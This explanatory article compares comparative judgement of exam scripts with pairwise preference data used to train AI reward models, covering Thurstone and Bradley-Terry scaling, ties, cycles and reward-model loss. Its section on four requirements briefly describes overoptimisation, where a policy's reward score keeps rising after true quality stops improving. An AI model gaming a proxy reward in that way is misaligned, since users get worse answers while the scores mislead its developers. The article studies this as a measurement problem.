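# Pooled expert pairwise judgments as a training signal for AI reward models

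## Choosing between two scripts and choosing between two AI answers

In comparative judgement, people repeatedly choose the better of two pieces of work, and a statistical model turns their pooled choices into a scale. Exam researchers use this method for essays, mathematics answers and other work that is hard to mark. Companies that build AI language models use much the same procedure. People choose the better of two AI outputs, and the company trains a second model, the reward model, to give any output a score that predicts such choices. The company then trains the language model to produce outputs that score highly.

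That last step makes the choices matter more than they do in exams. An exam scale only has to order the scripts that the judges have read, while a reward model's scores shape what an AI system writes for everyone who uses it. Exam researchers have spent about thirty years studying when pooled choices can be trusted. Much, but not all, of what they found applies to AI training.

### A session with scripts

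Suppose an exam board wants to assess fifty essays on one question. It loads the scripts (a script is one student's piece of work) into software that shows them to judges in pairs. *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) describes a system of this kind that runs in a web browser. A judge, usually a teacher or examiner, reads both scripts and picks the better one, without giving marks or using a rubric, the list of criteria or levels that ordinary markers use. *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, an explainer from No More Marking, a company that sells the service to schools, describes the decision as holistic. Judges still need to know what "better" means. In the mathematics assessments that Loughborough University's *Getting it right* describes, subject experts choose the script that is better on a broad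 quality such as conceptual understanding.

Each script appears in several pairs, with a different partner each time and usually before a different judge. Verhavert, De Maeyer and colleagues (2017), in *Scale Separation Reliability*, collected data from 15 assessments, most of them in schools and universities. The assessments averaged 51 pieces of work, 28 judges and 548 comparisons, or roughly twenty comparisons per judge. Each piece was compared 27 times on average. *Comparing the simplified pairs method*, a paper from the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, puts the likely minimum for reliable values at about ten comparisons per script.

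Fifty-one scripts make 1,275 possible pairs, so most sessions of that size leave many pairs unjudged. The statistical model estimates how the scripts in those pairs compare. Bramley (2007), in *Paired Comparison Methods*, explains that a script's place on the scale depends on both how often it won and where its opponents lie. A script that won half its comparisons against strong work therefore ends up above one that won half against weak work, even if no judge compared the two.

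The result is a line with the scripts spaced out along it. To turn their positions into marks, the board rescales the line to a convenient range and decides where the grades begin. It can also include some scripts from an earlier exam whose scale values it already knows. These anchor scripts link the new scale to the old one, so the same round of judging can both replace the marking and maintain the earlier exam's standard, as *Rank ordering and paired comparisons* (Bramley and Oates, 2011) points out.

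Bramley and Oates see the main theoretical attraction of comparing scripts in pairs as the removal of differences in how strict judges are. A strict examiner might give two essays a B where a lenient one would give both an A, but the two may well agree on which essay is better, because an examiner's general severity shifts both grades in the same direction. Differences in taste remain, so an examiner who cares more about spelling than colleagues do will still choose differently from them.

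### The same choice in AI training

Collecting comparisons of AI answers starts with prompts, the requests that users type. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests, as a rule of thumb, 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, some from real users and some synthetic, with four to eight answers to each. The answers should come from several models at several randomness settings, since a choice between two near-identical answers is uninformative. A judge then sees a prompt with two of its answers and says which is better. The two answers and the judge's choice form a preference pair, and the guide's final dataset holds 100,000 to 500,000 of these pairs.

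The guide recommends three human judges per pair and discards any pair on which fewer than 70 per cent of them agree. With three judges, a two-to-one split is only 67 per cent agreement, so the rule keeps only unanimous pairs. An exam board, by contrast, cannot drop a student because the examiners disagreed about the essay.

The next step is to train the reward model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual approach, which is to take a language model that already follows instructions and train it further on the preference pairs so that it gives a piece of text a single score. The training pushes the preferred output's score above the rejected one's. The reward model can then score answers that no judge has read, and the rest of the process depends on this.

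In the last stage, the developer trains the policy, the model that will talk to users. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial, guided by a reward) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This cycle repeats many times. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes this sequence of preferences, reward model and policy as the template still in use. RLHF is no longer the only part of a model's later training. Lambert lists it alongside supervised training on example answers and a newer kind of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. Developers use preference pairs for the qualities that no program can check.

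*ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on training reward models with less data, uses a dataset called MultiPref, which contains 5,323 prompts and 10,461 different answers. Each pair of answers has four judgments from a pool of 227 crowdworkers of differing expertise. There are about two answers per prompt, so a typical answer is compared with only one other. Collecting more judgments would be expensive. At the guide's price of $2 to $5 a comparison, 100,000 comparisons would cost at least $200,000. Lambert estimates that a judgment by an AI model costs under one cent, which explains why developers now collect many of their labels that way.

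| | Comparative judgement of scripts | Reward modelling |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Scripts, normally all on the same task | AI outputs, in pairs that answer the same prompt |
| Judgments per item | 27 on average, against many different scripts (Verhavert and colleagues) | Three or four, often against a single other output (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*; *ResponseRank*) |
| Judges | Teachers, examiners, subject experts | Mostly crowdworkers and contractors, some experts, increasingly AI models |
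| Use of the result | Marks and grades for those same scripts | Scores for new outputs, as a target for training the policy |

The difference in the number of judgments matters because a script's place on the scale comes from its own wins and losses, while an AI output has almost no such record. The reward model has to score the output from features of the text that it shares with thousands of others. If judges tended to prefer answers with a certain feature, that feature will affect the score of any answer that has it, whether or not it made the preferred answers better. Evidence that the exam scale is sound for work judges have seen does not automatically show that a reward model's predictions are sound for work they have not seen.

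The people choosing also differ. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the standard practice as training on the pooled pairwise preferences of many crowdworkers. The judges in exam research have years of practice judging one kind of work, so the findings apply most directly to a developer who hires doctors to compare medical answers, or programmers to compare code.

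### Where the two procedures come from

Both kinds of comparison descend from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that studies how sensations relate to physical quantities such as weight or brightness. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, extended its methods to qualities that no instrument can measure. He assumed that the same object makes a slightly different impression each time a person meets it. A person comparing two objects of similar quality will therefore sometimes reverse their ranking, and how often this happens gives a measure of how far apart the objects are. *A Law of Comparative Judgment* includes school work among its examples, in the form of handwriting specimens and English compositions.

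The formula most people now use has a separate origin. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo, who published it in 1928 in work on chess. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, the statisticians it is named after, rediscovered it independently in 1952. It usually gives results very close to Thurstone's. Hamilton and colleagues list educational assessment and language model development among its present uses, along with wine tasting, animal behaviour and university rankings.

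Alastair Pollitt, then director of research at the Cambridge exam board, brought comparative judgement into English exam research in the 1990s. He first applied it to video recordings of speaking tests, and then to the old problem of whether an A from one English exam board is worth the same as an A in the same subject from another. In 2004 he proposed that it replace marking altogether. In support, *Comparative judgement for assessment* (Pollitt, 2012) points out that marking is little more than two centuries old and that universities adopted it mainly to cope with growing numbers of graduates. Bramley and Oates, writing in 2011 for Cambridge Assessment, Pollitt's former employer, were more cautious. They thought the method worked best for carrying a standard from one year's exam to the next in the same subject, and wanted more research before anyone used it in place of marks. Schools have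 been less hesitant, at least for writing, and No More Marking reports that nearly three million pieces have been assessed since 2017.

Pairwise choices entered the training of modern AI systems in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. They wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs on tasks for which nobody could easily write down a reward, such as doing a backflip. They showed contractors pairs of one- or two-second video clips and asked which clip was closer to the goal. The contractors had a sentence or two of instructions and typically took three to five seconds to choose. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to fit a reward model to these choices, and the model's scores served as the reward in training. Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for most tasks. The researchers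 preferred choices to numerical ratings partly because people found choices easier to give in some tasks.

The move to language took a few more years. According to Lambert and colleagues, the first work on language models, in 2019, had people pick the best of four continuations, and research on summarising text switched to pairs in 2020. OpenAI then used the method for ChatGPT, released in 2022. Judging text can be much harder than judging a simulated robot's movements. Almost anyone can tell within two seconds whether the robot has done a backflip, but deciding which of two explanations of a tax rule is better may require a tax adviser, who might need more than two minutes.

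### Consistent and wrong

Exam researchers distinguish between a scale's reliability and its validity. A scale is reliable if other judges, or the same judges on another day, would produce the same order. It is valid if it measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

Pooling judgments cancels the errors that differ from judge to judge, but not the errors that judges share. If thirty teachers compare essays for the strength of their arguments, they might all favour neater handwriting without noticing it. Thirty other teachers with the same habit would produce a scale that matches the first almost script for script. The results would pass any test of consistency, even though both scales rank handwriting. Adding another hundred such teachers would only make that ranking more precise.

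Exam boards sometimes give up validity to gain reliability. According to Loughborough University, the need to mark thousands of mathematics papers quickly led to exams made up almost entirely of short questions. Markers rarely disagree about short questions, which makes the marking more reliable, but such exams miss much of what it means to understand mathematics. Comparative judgement is appealing partly because it lets examiners set longer and more open questions again.

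The same gap can appear in AI training. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe a judge who is asked to pick the more helpful answer and always reads "helpful" as "informative". Another judge may read it as "emotionally supportive". Both may be perfectly consistent from one week to the next, so no consistency check would reveal the problem. They argue that developers have put great effort into pooling labels and too little into asking what the labels measure. But where one answer is clearly better than the other, they expect most choices to reflect a real and stable preference.

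### What would make the choices a sound basis

Pooled expert choices are a sound basis for training a reward model if they meet four requirements.

1. The judges agree enough. If a second panel from the same pool of experts would order the outputs quite differently, the scores mostly record who happened to be on the first panel. Complete agreement is not the goal, since the method infers distances from how often judges split, and a pair on which everyone agrees gives the order without the distance.

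2. The pooled scale measures the intended quality. Somebody has to specify that quality before the judging starts, and the judges have to share the specification. Thurstone already saw the danger in moving from one observer to a group. He thought it safe to treat a group's impressions of a composition as he treated one person's, provided the group was not divided by prejudices about particular elements of the work.

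3. The scale stays stable over time. Developers collect preference pairs over months and add to old datasets, so a choice made this year should express the same standard as a choice made last year. Lambert and colleagues note that the mathematics of reinforcement learning assumes a fixed reward, while human preferences keep drifting.

4. The score survives being used as a training target. Lambert calls the reward signal at best a proxy for the real objective. Push a policy hard enough towards a proxy and the score may go on rising after the true quality has stopped improving or begun to fall, which is known as overoptimisation.

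Exam research has a lot to offer on agreement between judges, the quality they are meant to judge, and stability over time. It has much less to offer on using a score as a target, because students finish their scripts before the judging begins, and they and their teachers learn what examiners like only slowly, from a few results a year. A policy in training produces thousands of new answers, gets a score for each, and changes a little every time in whatever direction the score rewards. This process can amplify a flaw in the scoring that is too small to affect a ranking of fifty essays.

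## How choices become a scale in the Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models

A judge who compares two scripts says which one is better, but not by how much. The Thurstone and Bradley-Terry models both estimate the distance between scripts from the proportion of comparisons each script wins, using different curves to convert that proportion into a distance.

### Thurstone's law

In Thurstone's model, the impressions that script A makes over many readings form a normal distribution (a bell curve) around a central value, a, which is A's place on the scale. The impressions of script B form another bell curve around b. A script whose impressions vary more has a wider curve, and the standard deviation measures this spread.

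In a comparison, each script produces one impression, and the judge picks the script with the higher one. A therefore wins whenever its impression minus B's is above zero. The difference between the two impressions also follows a bell curve, with its centre at a − b and a standard deviation of

s = √(σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB)

Here σA and σB are the spreads of the two scripts, and r is the correlation between their impressions within one comparison. The chance that the difference is above zero is

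P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / s)

where Φ, the normal distribution function, gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. If a equals b, the chance is 50 per cent. If a is higher than b by exactly s, it is 84 per cent. To build a scale, the researcher runs the formula backwards, from the observed proportion of wins to the distance a − b.

The correlation r allows for influences that affect a judge's impressions of both scripts at once. A judge in a generous mood may think better of both, which makes r positive, while an unusually good script may make the other look worse, which makes r negative. Thurstone thought it safe to set r to zero for complex material such as handwriting.

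If every pair had its own correlation, there would be more unknowns than observed proportions to calculate them from. Thurstone therefore listed five cases, each simpler than the one before. Case V assumes that all scripts have the same spread and that r is zero. Then s is 1.4142 times that spread for every pair, and the proportion of wins alone determines the distance. Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the method of paired comparisons*, relaxed the assumption about r, requiring only that it be the same for every pair. An equal correlation changes s by the same factor for every pair, which changes only the unit of the scale.

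Equal spread is a riskier assumption. Thurstone's *Equally Often Noticed Differences* considers two specimens of the same average excellence, one of which people judge much less consistently. When judges compare each with a weaker specimen, the inconsistent one wins less often, so Case V would place it lower on the scale. An unconventional essay that some readers love and others dislike could be underrated in the same way. The error is limited, since Mosteller showed in the second part of his paper that one script with an unusual spread ends up in the wrong place while the others keep their correct spacing. Thurstone warned against assuming equal spread without a test, and in *Stimulus Dispersions in the Method of Constant Stimuli* he later offered a criterion for deciding when the data require a model with unequal spreads.

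### From the normal curve to the logistic

The Bradley-Terry model keeps Thurstone's idea that a choice depends on the difference between two scale values, but replaces the normal curve with the logistic curve, which has almost the same S shape:

P(A over B) = exp(a − b) / (1 + exp(a − b))

The logistic curve makes the arithmetic easy because the odds that A beats B are exp(a − b). The distance between two scripts is therefore the natural logarithm of the odds, measured in logits. A script one logit above another beats it about 73 per cent of the time, and a script two logits above wins about 88 per cent.

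Hamilton and colleagues collect many ways to derive this formula. One keeps Thurstone's fluctuating impressions but assumes they follow an extreme value distribution, a skewed curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random quantities. The difference between two such impressions then follows the logistic curve exactly. Another requires the odds of A over C to equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C, and Bradley-Terry is the model that meets this requirement.

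Another reason for exam researchers to adopt Bradley-Terry was that they already used nearly the same formula for ordinary tests. In the Rasch model, the chance that a student answers a question correctly is exp(ability − difficulty) / (1 + exp(ability − difficulty)). Replacing the student with one script and the question with another gives Bradley-Terry. Crompvoets, Béguin and Sijtsma (2022), in *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment*, credit David Andrich with showing the equivalence in 1978. They also point out that any number of new students can answer a test question, while a script is compared only with the other scripts in its set, so each new comparison slightly shifts every estimate.

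### Three scripts

Suppose A beats B in 8 of 10 comparisons, B beats C in 6 of 10, and nobody has compared A with C. Each model turns the two proportions into distances, adds them, and turns the total back into a probability that A beats C.

| | Bradley-Terry, in logits | Thurstone, in units of s |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | ln 4 = 1.386 | 0.842 |
| B above C | ln 1.5 = 0.405 | 0.253 |
| A above C | ln 6 = 1.792 | 1.095 |
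| Predicted chance that A beats C | 6/7 = 0.857 | 0.863 |

It would take more than ten thousand comparisons of A with C to tell these two predictions apart.

The small number of comparisons matters far more than the choice of curve. With ten comparisons per pair, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the distance from A to C runs from about −0.2 to 3.8 logits, which corresponds to a chance of about 45 to 98 per cent that A beats C.

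### Fitting many comparisons at once

In the example, A and C are linked only through B. In a real session, many chains of comparisons link any two scripts, and they rarely imply exactly the same difference in scale value. Suppose judges compare A with C ten times and each script wins five times. The comparisons with B implied about 8.6 wins for A, so no set of scale values can reproduce all three results.

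The usual way to estimate the scale values is maximum likelihood. Software starts with trial values and adjusts them until the full set of observed choices is as probable as possible under the model. In the Bradley-Terry model, each script's predicted number of wins across all its comparisons then equals its actual number.

In the example, A has 13 wins, C has 9 and B has 8. Each script was compared ten times with each of the other two, so the order on the scale follows the number of wins. C is slightly above B because it did better against A, even though B beat C six times to four. The fitted model gives A a 67 per cent chance of beating B and a 63 per cent chance of beating C.

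Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, demonstrates the calculation on a taste test of four versions of one product. Tasters made 372 comparisons but never compared version 3 with version 4. The calculation gives all four versions the same starting value, then repeatedly updates each value using that version's wins and its opponents' current values. About ten rounds are usually enough for four-decimal accuracy. The final values give version 3 a 62 per cent chance of beating version 4, based entirely on how each did against versions 1 and 2.

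Such predictions need a chain of comparisons between the items. Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives the example of two studies of drinks. A researcher can put all the drinks on one scale if the studies share at least one drink, but otherwise the data contain no information about how the drinks in one study compare with those in the other. Crompvoets and colleagues avoided this problem in their simulations by starting with a ring of comparisons, in which each item was compared with the next and the last with the first.

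AI preference data lack these connections because judges compare only answers to the same prompt. MultiPref has 5,323 prompts, so its comparisons form thousands of unconnected groups. Bradley-Terry alone cannot rank the better answer to a tax question against the better answer to a gardening question. A reward model links the groups by scoring every answer with the same neural network, but that link comes from the network rather than from any judge's choice.

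Even a fully connected set of comparisons determines only the differences between scale values. Adding five to every value leaves every prediction unchanged, so the researcher has to choose a zero point, usually by setting the average or one item to zero. Cattelan illustrates this with 303 Vienna students who compared six universities for a semester abroad. With Stockholm at zero, London scores 0.982 and Paris 0.561 on the Thurstone scale. These figures show that students preferred London to Paris, but not whether they liked either. As Cattelan notes, two people can make identical choices even if one likes all the options and the other dislikes them all. Similarly, an answer can get a high reward score because it is better than the alternatives and still not be good enough to give to a user.

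The unit also depends on the judges. A logit measures distance relative to the inconsistency of the choices, so a more consistent panel would spread the same scripts further apart. A two-logit gap from one panel may not represent the same difference in quality as a two-logit gap from another.

### Scripts that win every time

If a script wins all its comparisons, maximum likelihood gives it no finite score. The predicted number of wins has to equal the number of comparisons, which requires a 100 per cent chance of winning each one, and the logistic curve reaches 100 per cent only at infinity. The score of a script that loses every time goes to minus infinity. Likewise, if every script in one group beats every script it meets from another, the data give the order within each group but no distance between the groups.

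Perfect records, meaning all wins or all losses, are common when each script has few comparisons. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, reanalysed judgments of 150 essays from GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at about sixteen. In a round with random pairs and about 13 judgments per essay, eight essays had perfect records. The problem is nearly universal in AI training, because an answer that a single judge has compared with only one other answer always has a perfect record.

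The remedy is a penalty, a small adjustment that pulls extreme estimates back towards the middle. Hamilton and Tawn compare four.

- The epsilon adjustment, which the software behind No More Marking's analyses uses, slightly changes the number of wins. At its default setting of 0.3, a script with 20 wins out of 20 counts as having 19.7. Against opponents of average quality, this places it about 4.2 logits above them.
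- The alpha adjustment adds a small fraction of a win and a small fraction of a loss between every two scripts in the set.
- The dummy item method gives every script a fraction of a win and a fraction of a loss against an imaginary script of average quality.
- Firth's method, named after the statistician David Firth, calculates the adjustment from the amount of information in the comparisons, so the researcher has no constant to choose.

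Even without perfect records, estimates from few comparisons tend to be too spread out, because chance errors away from the average are larger than chance errors towards it. If a script that should win 80 per cent of the time against average opponents wins eight comparisons in ten, its estimate is 1.39 logits. Nine wins would raise the estimate by 0.81, to 2.20, while seven would lower it by 0.54, to 0.85.

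Crompvoets and colleagues simulated sets of 20 to 100 items with known true values to find how many comparisons are needed to estimate the variance of those values accurately without a penalty. The average ranged from 24 to 119 comparisons per item and was highest for a small set of items of similar quality. They warn that with fewer than 24 comparisons per item, the estimated variance is likely to be too high.

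Penalties remove much of this bias when the pairs are random. Hamilton and Tawn simulated sets of 100 scripts with 20 comparisons each, and all four methods worked well. Without a penalty, the scale values from the random round of GCSE essays had a published standard deviation of 1.77 logits. This fell to 1.52 when Hamilton and Tawn added the judgments from two other rounds, which brought the average to 31 per essay. With Firth's method, the standard deviation was 1.39 for the random round and 1.40 for all the judgments. They recommend Firth's method for random pairs. The penalties work less well when software pairs scripts of similar quality, so they propose an extra correction for that case, based on simulating the whole assessment again.

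They also complain that researchers often publish studies without reporting which penalty they used, if any. The omission matters little to an exam board that only wants a rank order, but a developer who trains an AI system on the scores needs to know the penalty, because the size of a score difference affects how strongly training favours one answer over another.

### The assumptions and how to test them

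Besides equal spread, the models assume that one dimension of quality explains the choices, that the choices are independent of one another, and that all judges use the same scale.

To test for a single dimension, a researcher can compare the fitted model with one that gives every pair its own probability, and Bradley describes the standard version of this test. With t items there are t(t − 1)/2 pairs, which Bradley-Terry fits with only t − 1 distances. This leaves (t − 1)(t − 2)/2 ways (degrees of freedom) in which the data could contradict the model. The model passed easily on the taste-test data. In the three-script example, the test statistic is about 2.3, below the usual threshold of 3.84, so even the awkward five-to-five result could be chance. With twenty comparisons per pair and the same proportions, the statistic would be about 4.6 and the model would fail.

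Bradley found that the model usually fits data from food research and consumer testing. When it does not, this is often because some items have a characteristic that the others lack, which sways choices whenever one of those items appears. An essay with a striking personal story might have the same effect in a set where the other essays have none.

Exam sessions seldom repeat a pair often enough for this test to be very useful. The test is even less useful in AI training when a prompt has only two answers, because t is then 2 and there are no degrees of freedom. Bradley-Terry fits any result perfectly in that case, so the data for that prompt cannot show whether the assumption is true. A developer who wants to check the assumption needs at least three answers to the same prompt and several judgments of every pair.

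Judges can also compare work on different qualities separately. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) fitted separate Bradley-Terry scales for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality, using a collection of 1,271 arguments that crowdworkers had compared on each quality separately. If such scales rank the same work differently, a single overall scale depends on how much weight judges happen to give each quality.

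Independence is doubtful when one judge makes many comparisons. A teacher who dislikes flowery prose and sees the same flowery essay eight times is largely repeating one opinion, but the model treats the choices as eight independent pieces of evidence. Cattelan reviews models that allow for such dependence, and a researcher can check whether they fit better. A simpler check is to recalculate the scale many times, each time with a new random selection of judges, keeping or dropping all of a judge's choices together. If the estimates vary by much more than their ordinary standard errors, the choices were not independent.

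The order in which a judge sees the two items can also affect the choice. Bradley describes an extended model with one extra parameter for the advantage of coming first, and a test of whether that advantage is real. Many researchers instead show each item first equally often and hope that the effect cancels out. According to Bradley, the models of order effects do not support the idea that it cancels exactly.

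To test whether judges share a scale, a researcher can fit the model separately for different judges or groups and compare the results with the pooled fit. Bradley gives an example in which two judges compared roast pork from pigs on three diets, five times per pair. The first judge chose the three diets 1, 7 and 7 times, and the second chose them 7, 5 and 3 times. The pooled totals are 8, 12 and 10, and a test shows no clear difference between the diets (the test statistic is 1.07, and the usual threshold is 5.99). The test for disagreement between the judges gives 8.50. Each judge had clear preferences, but these largely cancelled out when pooled, so someone who saw only the pooled scale would conclude that diet made little difference to the taste.

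### Cycles

Sometimes judges prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No line can represent all three choices, but a single cycle does not mean the model is wrong. If A, B and C are equally good and judges compare each pair once, a cycle appears a quarter of the time by chance. With the scale values from the first version of the three-script example, a cycle appears about 14 per cent of the time.

Under Bradley-Terry, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A is exactly as likely as its reverse, as Hamilton and colleagues explain. In the example, each direction has a probability of about 7 per cent. If judges repeat the comparisons many times and one direction is clearly more common, something other than a single quality is driving the choices. Perhaps judges prefer A to B for its argument, B to C for its evidence and C to A for its style.

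A panel can also produce a cycle when none of its members do. Suppose one judge ranks the scripts A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Each judge is consistent, yet the panel prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, all by two votes to one. Every script has three wins and three losses, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same value, as it would for three scripts that nobody could tell apart. The estimates depend only on how many times each pair was compared and how many comparisons each script won in total, and a cycle in either direction adds one win to every script in it. To find cycles, a researcher must check the results for individual pairs.

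Gray, Rahat and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Comparative Judgement*, object that nobody observes the underlying scores, and that real judges can violate the consistent ordering that such scores imply. They instead estimate a separate probability for each pair. Before any comparisons, they treat every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, and each choice then shifts the estimate for that pair. If A beats B eight times in ten, the average estimate is 75 per cent. This method allows for cycles, in which judges prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and it may suit a teacher who only needs a ranking. But if A beats B and B beats C, the estimate for A against C stays at 50 per cent until a judge compares them directly. A reward model has to score answers that no judge has compared, so it needs some assumption that carries information from one pair to another.

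### Ties

Thurstone's law and the basic Bradley-Terry model require a choice in every comparison, and assessments commonly do too. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments*, a Virginia Tech thesis, notes that judges frequently have no preference, and that researchers have either banned ties, ignored them, or divided them equally or at random between the two items.

Ignoring ties exaggerates differences. Suppose A beats B eight times, loses twice and ties ten times. Without the ties, the distance between them is 1.39 logits. If each tie counts as half a win for each item, A has 13 wins out of 20 and the distance falls to 0.62. Ocampo and colleagues enter each tie as two comparisons, one won by each item. This also shrinks the distance, to 0.41 in this example, but it gives a tie twice the weight of an ordinary choice.

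More careful methods treat a tie as an outcome with its own probability. In a version Cattelan describes, the judge declares a tie whenever the difference between the two impressions falls below a threshold, which the software estimates along with the scale values. For the Vienna students, the estimated threshold implies that someone choosing between two equally attractive universities would express no preference about 12 per cent of the time. Allowing for ties in this way barely changed the universities' scale values, with London's rising from 0.982 to 0.998.

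Discarding every pair on which judges disagree causes a distortion similar to the one caused by ignoring ties. It removes the close calls and leaves only pairs for which every judge chose the same winner.

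## How a reward model is fitted to pairwise choices

Developers fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, using a neural network to calculate each answer's scale value from the text of the prompt and the answer, whereas each exam script has a value of its own.

### The loss for one pair

Let r(x, y) be the score that the network gives to answer y to prompt x. Under Bradley-Terry, the chance that a judge prefers the chosen answer to the rejected one is σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), where σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). Maximum likelihood multiplies these probabilities together over all the pairs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the sum into something to minimise. Each pair then contributes

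loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) sets out this standard training loss. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the whole procedure as logistic regression on reward differences.

Suppose the chosen answer scores 1 point more than the rejected one. The predicted chance of the judge's choice is σ(1) = 0.731, so the loss is 0.313. The gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the gap between the two scores widens, is 0.731 − 1 = −0.269. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the other's. If the chosen answer instead scores 1 point less, the loss is 1.313 and the gradient is −0.731, so the push on the scores is 2.7 times as strong.

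The push weakens as the gap grows, to 0.007 at a gap of 5, but it never reaches zero. Training on a single pair with one label would therefore widen the gap without limit, just as the estimated score of a script that wins every comparison grows without limit. In practice, the gap stays finite because other pairs also affect the same network and the developer eventually stops training.

The loss needs adjusting for reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, because the verdict can change from one run to the next. *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* (2025) shows that the likelihood must then average over the possible lines of reasoning. If half of them give the expert's choice a probability of 0.9 and half give it 0.5, the correct loss is −log 0.7 = 0.357. Averaging the two separate losses would instead give 0.399.

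### One value per script, one function for every answer

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, separate two uses of the Bradley-Terry model. The first is to estimate a value for each competitor, as in a public arena where people compared 130 language models more than 1.7 million times, so that each model had over 26,000 matches on average. The second is to predict values from features. Reward models fall under the second use because they have so little data on any one answer. If each of N answers appears in a single pair, there are N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate values takes at least on the order of N log N. Statisticians had already met this problem in sport, where analysts want to rate a team before it has played. In 1973 Springall made each competitor's value a weighted sum of its measured characteristics. A reward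 model does something similar with features that its network has learned.

Random mistakes tend to cancel in both methods, but for different reasons. If one judge misreads an exam script, nineteen other judgments of the same script outweigh the mistake. An answer to be scored by the reward model may have only a single label, but the network also fits thousands of pairs with similar answers, and those labels can outweigh a careless one.

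Mistakes that judges share, like the teachers' liking for neat handwriting, do not cancel when their judgments are pooled. For example, judges might compare 10,000 pairs of equally good answers, where only one answer in each pair has bullet points, and pick that answer 60 per cent of the time. A reward model with a single feature for bullet points would give it a weight of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.405 logits, with a standard error of about 0.02 (it would be about 0.2 with only 100 pairs). The model then adds 0.405 logits to the score of every answer with bullet points, including answers on subjects that no judge saw. An exam scale can contain the same bias, but it affects only the scripts in the set, and an examiner can reread any that seem misplaced.

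Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, the differences between a network's scores converge on the true differences in quality. They assume that quality varies smoothly with the embedding, the list of numbers by which a language model represents a text, and that few pairs are extremely one-sided. They also treat each judge's bias as a random draw centred on zero. If most judges share a liking for bullet points, this last assumption fails, and the scores converge on quality plus the shared bias.

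### A constant for each prompt

The loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a reward model scores two answers to a tax question 2 and 1, and two answers to a gardening question 3 and 2.5. Adding 10 to both tax scores leaves the predicted choices and the loss unchanged, but the better tax answer now scores far above the better gardening answer. The judges' choices therefore determine each prompt's scores only up to an added constant.

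The constants are harmless when training a policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt lead to the same optimal policy, since a policy only chooses among answers to the same prompt. A developer can also compare the average scores of two policies on the same prompts, because the constants cancel. The constants cause problems when someone uses the score as an absolute measure, for example by blocking every answer below 2, or by concluding that a policy is worse at law than at medicine because its average score is lower on legal prompts.

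One remedy is to have judges compare answers to different prompts. Sun and colleagues tried this with 40,000 simulated labels, using an existing reward model with added errors as the judge. Reward models trained on these cross-prompt pairs were better at picking out good answers than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The main reason seems to be that one model's answers to the same prompt are often close in quality, and judges mislabel close pairs more often. The advantage shrank when the researchers paired the best and worst of ten answers to each prompt.

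It is less clear whether human experts could compare answers to different questions. A simulated judge only subtracts one score from another, but a doctor comparing an answer about asthma with one about a sprained ankle must first decide what "better" means. Even Pollitt's comparisons between exam boards stayed within one subject.

### Ten votes and one label

When several judges have compared the same pair, developers more commonly train on a single label, usually the majority vote, according to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026). They can also train on the proportion of votes for each answer or keep every vote as a separate example.

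Suppose ten judges split 6 to 4 between two answers, and let g be the score of the answer with six votes minus the score of the other.

| Training label | Loss | Gradient at g = 0 | Gradient at g = 1 | Gap with the lowest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | −log σ(g) | −0.5 | −0.269 | None: wider is always better |
| Proportion | −0.6 log σ(g) − 0.4 log σ(−g) | −0.1 | +0.131 | 0.405 |
| Ten separate votes | Ten times the loss for the proportion | −1.0 | +1.31 | 0.405 |

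The majority vote treats this pair exactly like one that split 10 to 0, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. With the other two labels, training pushes the scores back together once the gap passes 0.405, where the predicted chance is 60 per cent. Separate votes give the pair ten times the weight of a pair with one vote, which is reasonable if the ten votes are independent evidence. A developer who disagrees can divide the weight by the number of votes.

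Software can also draw one of the ten votes at random on each pass through the data. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, prove that this has the same expected loss as training on the proportion. They tested the three methods on 10,000 photographs that many people had labelled. Majority labels lowered accuracy only slightly (85.7 per cent, against about 87 for the other two methods), but they made the predicted probabilities much less reliable, with an average error of 0.07 rather than 0.02.

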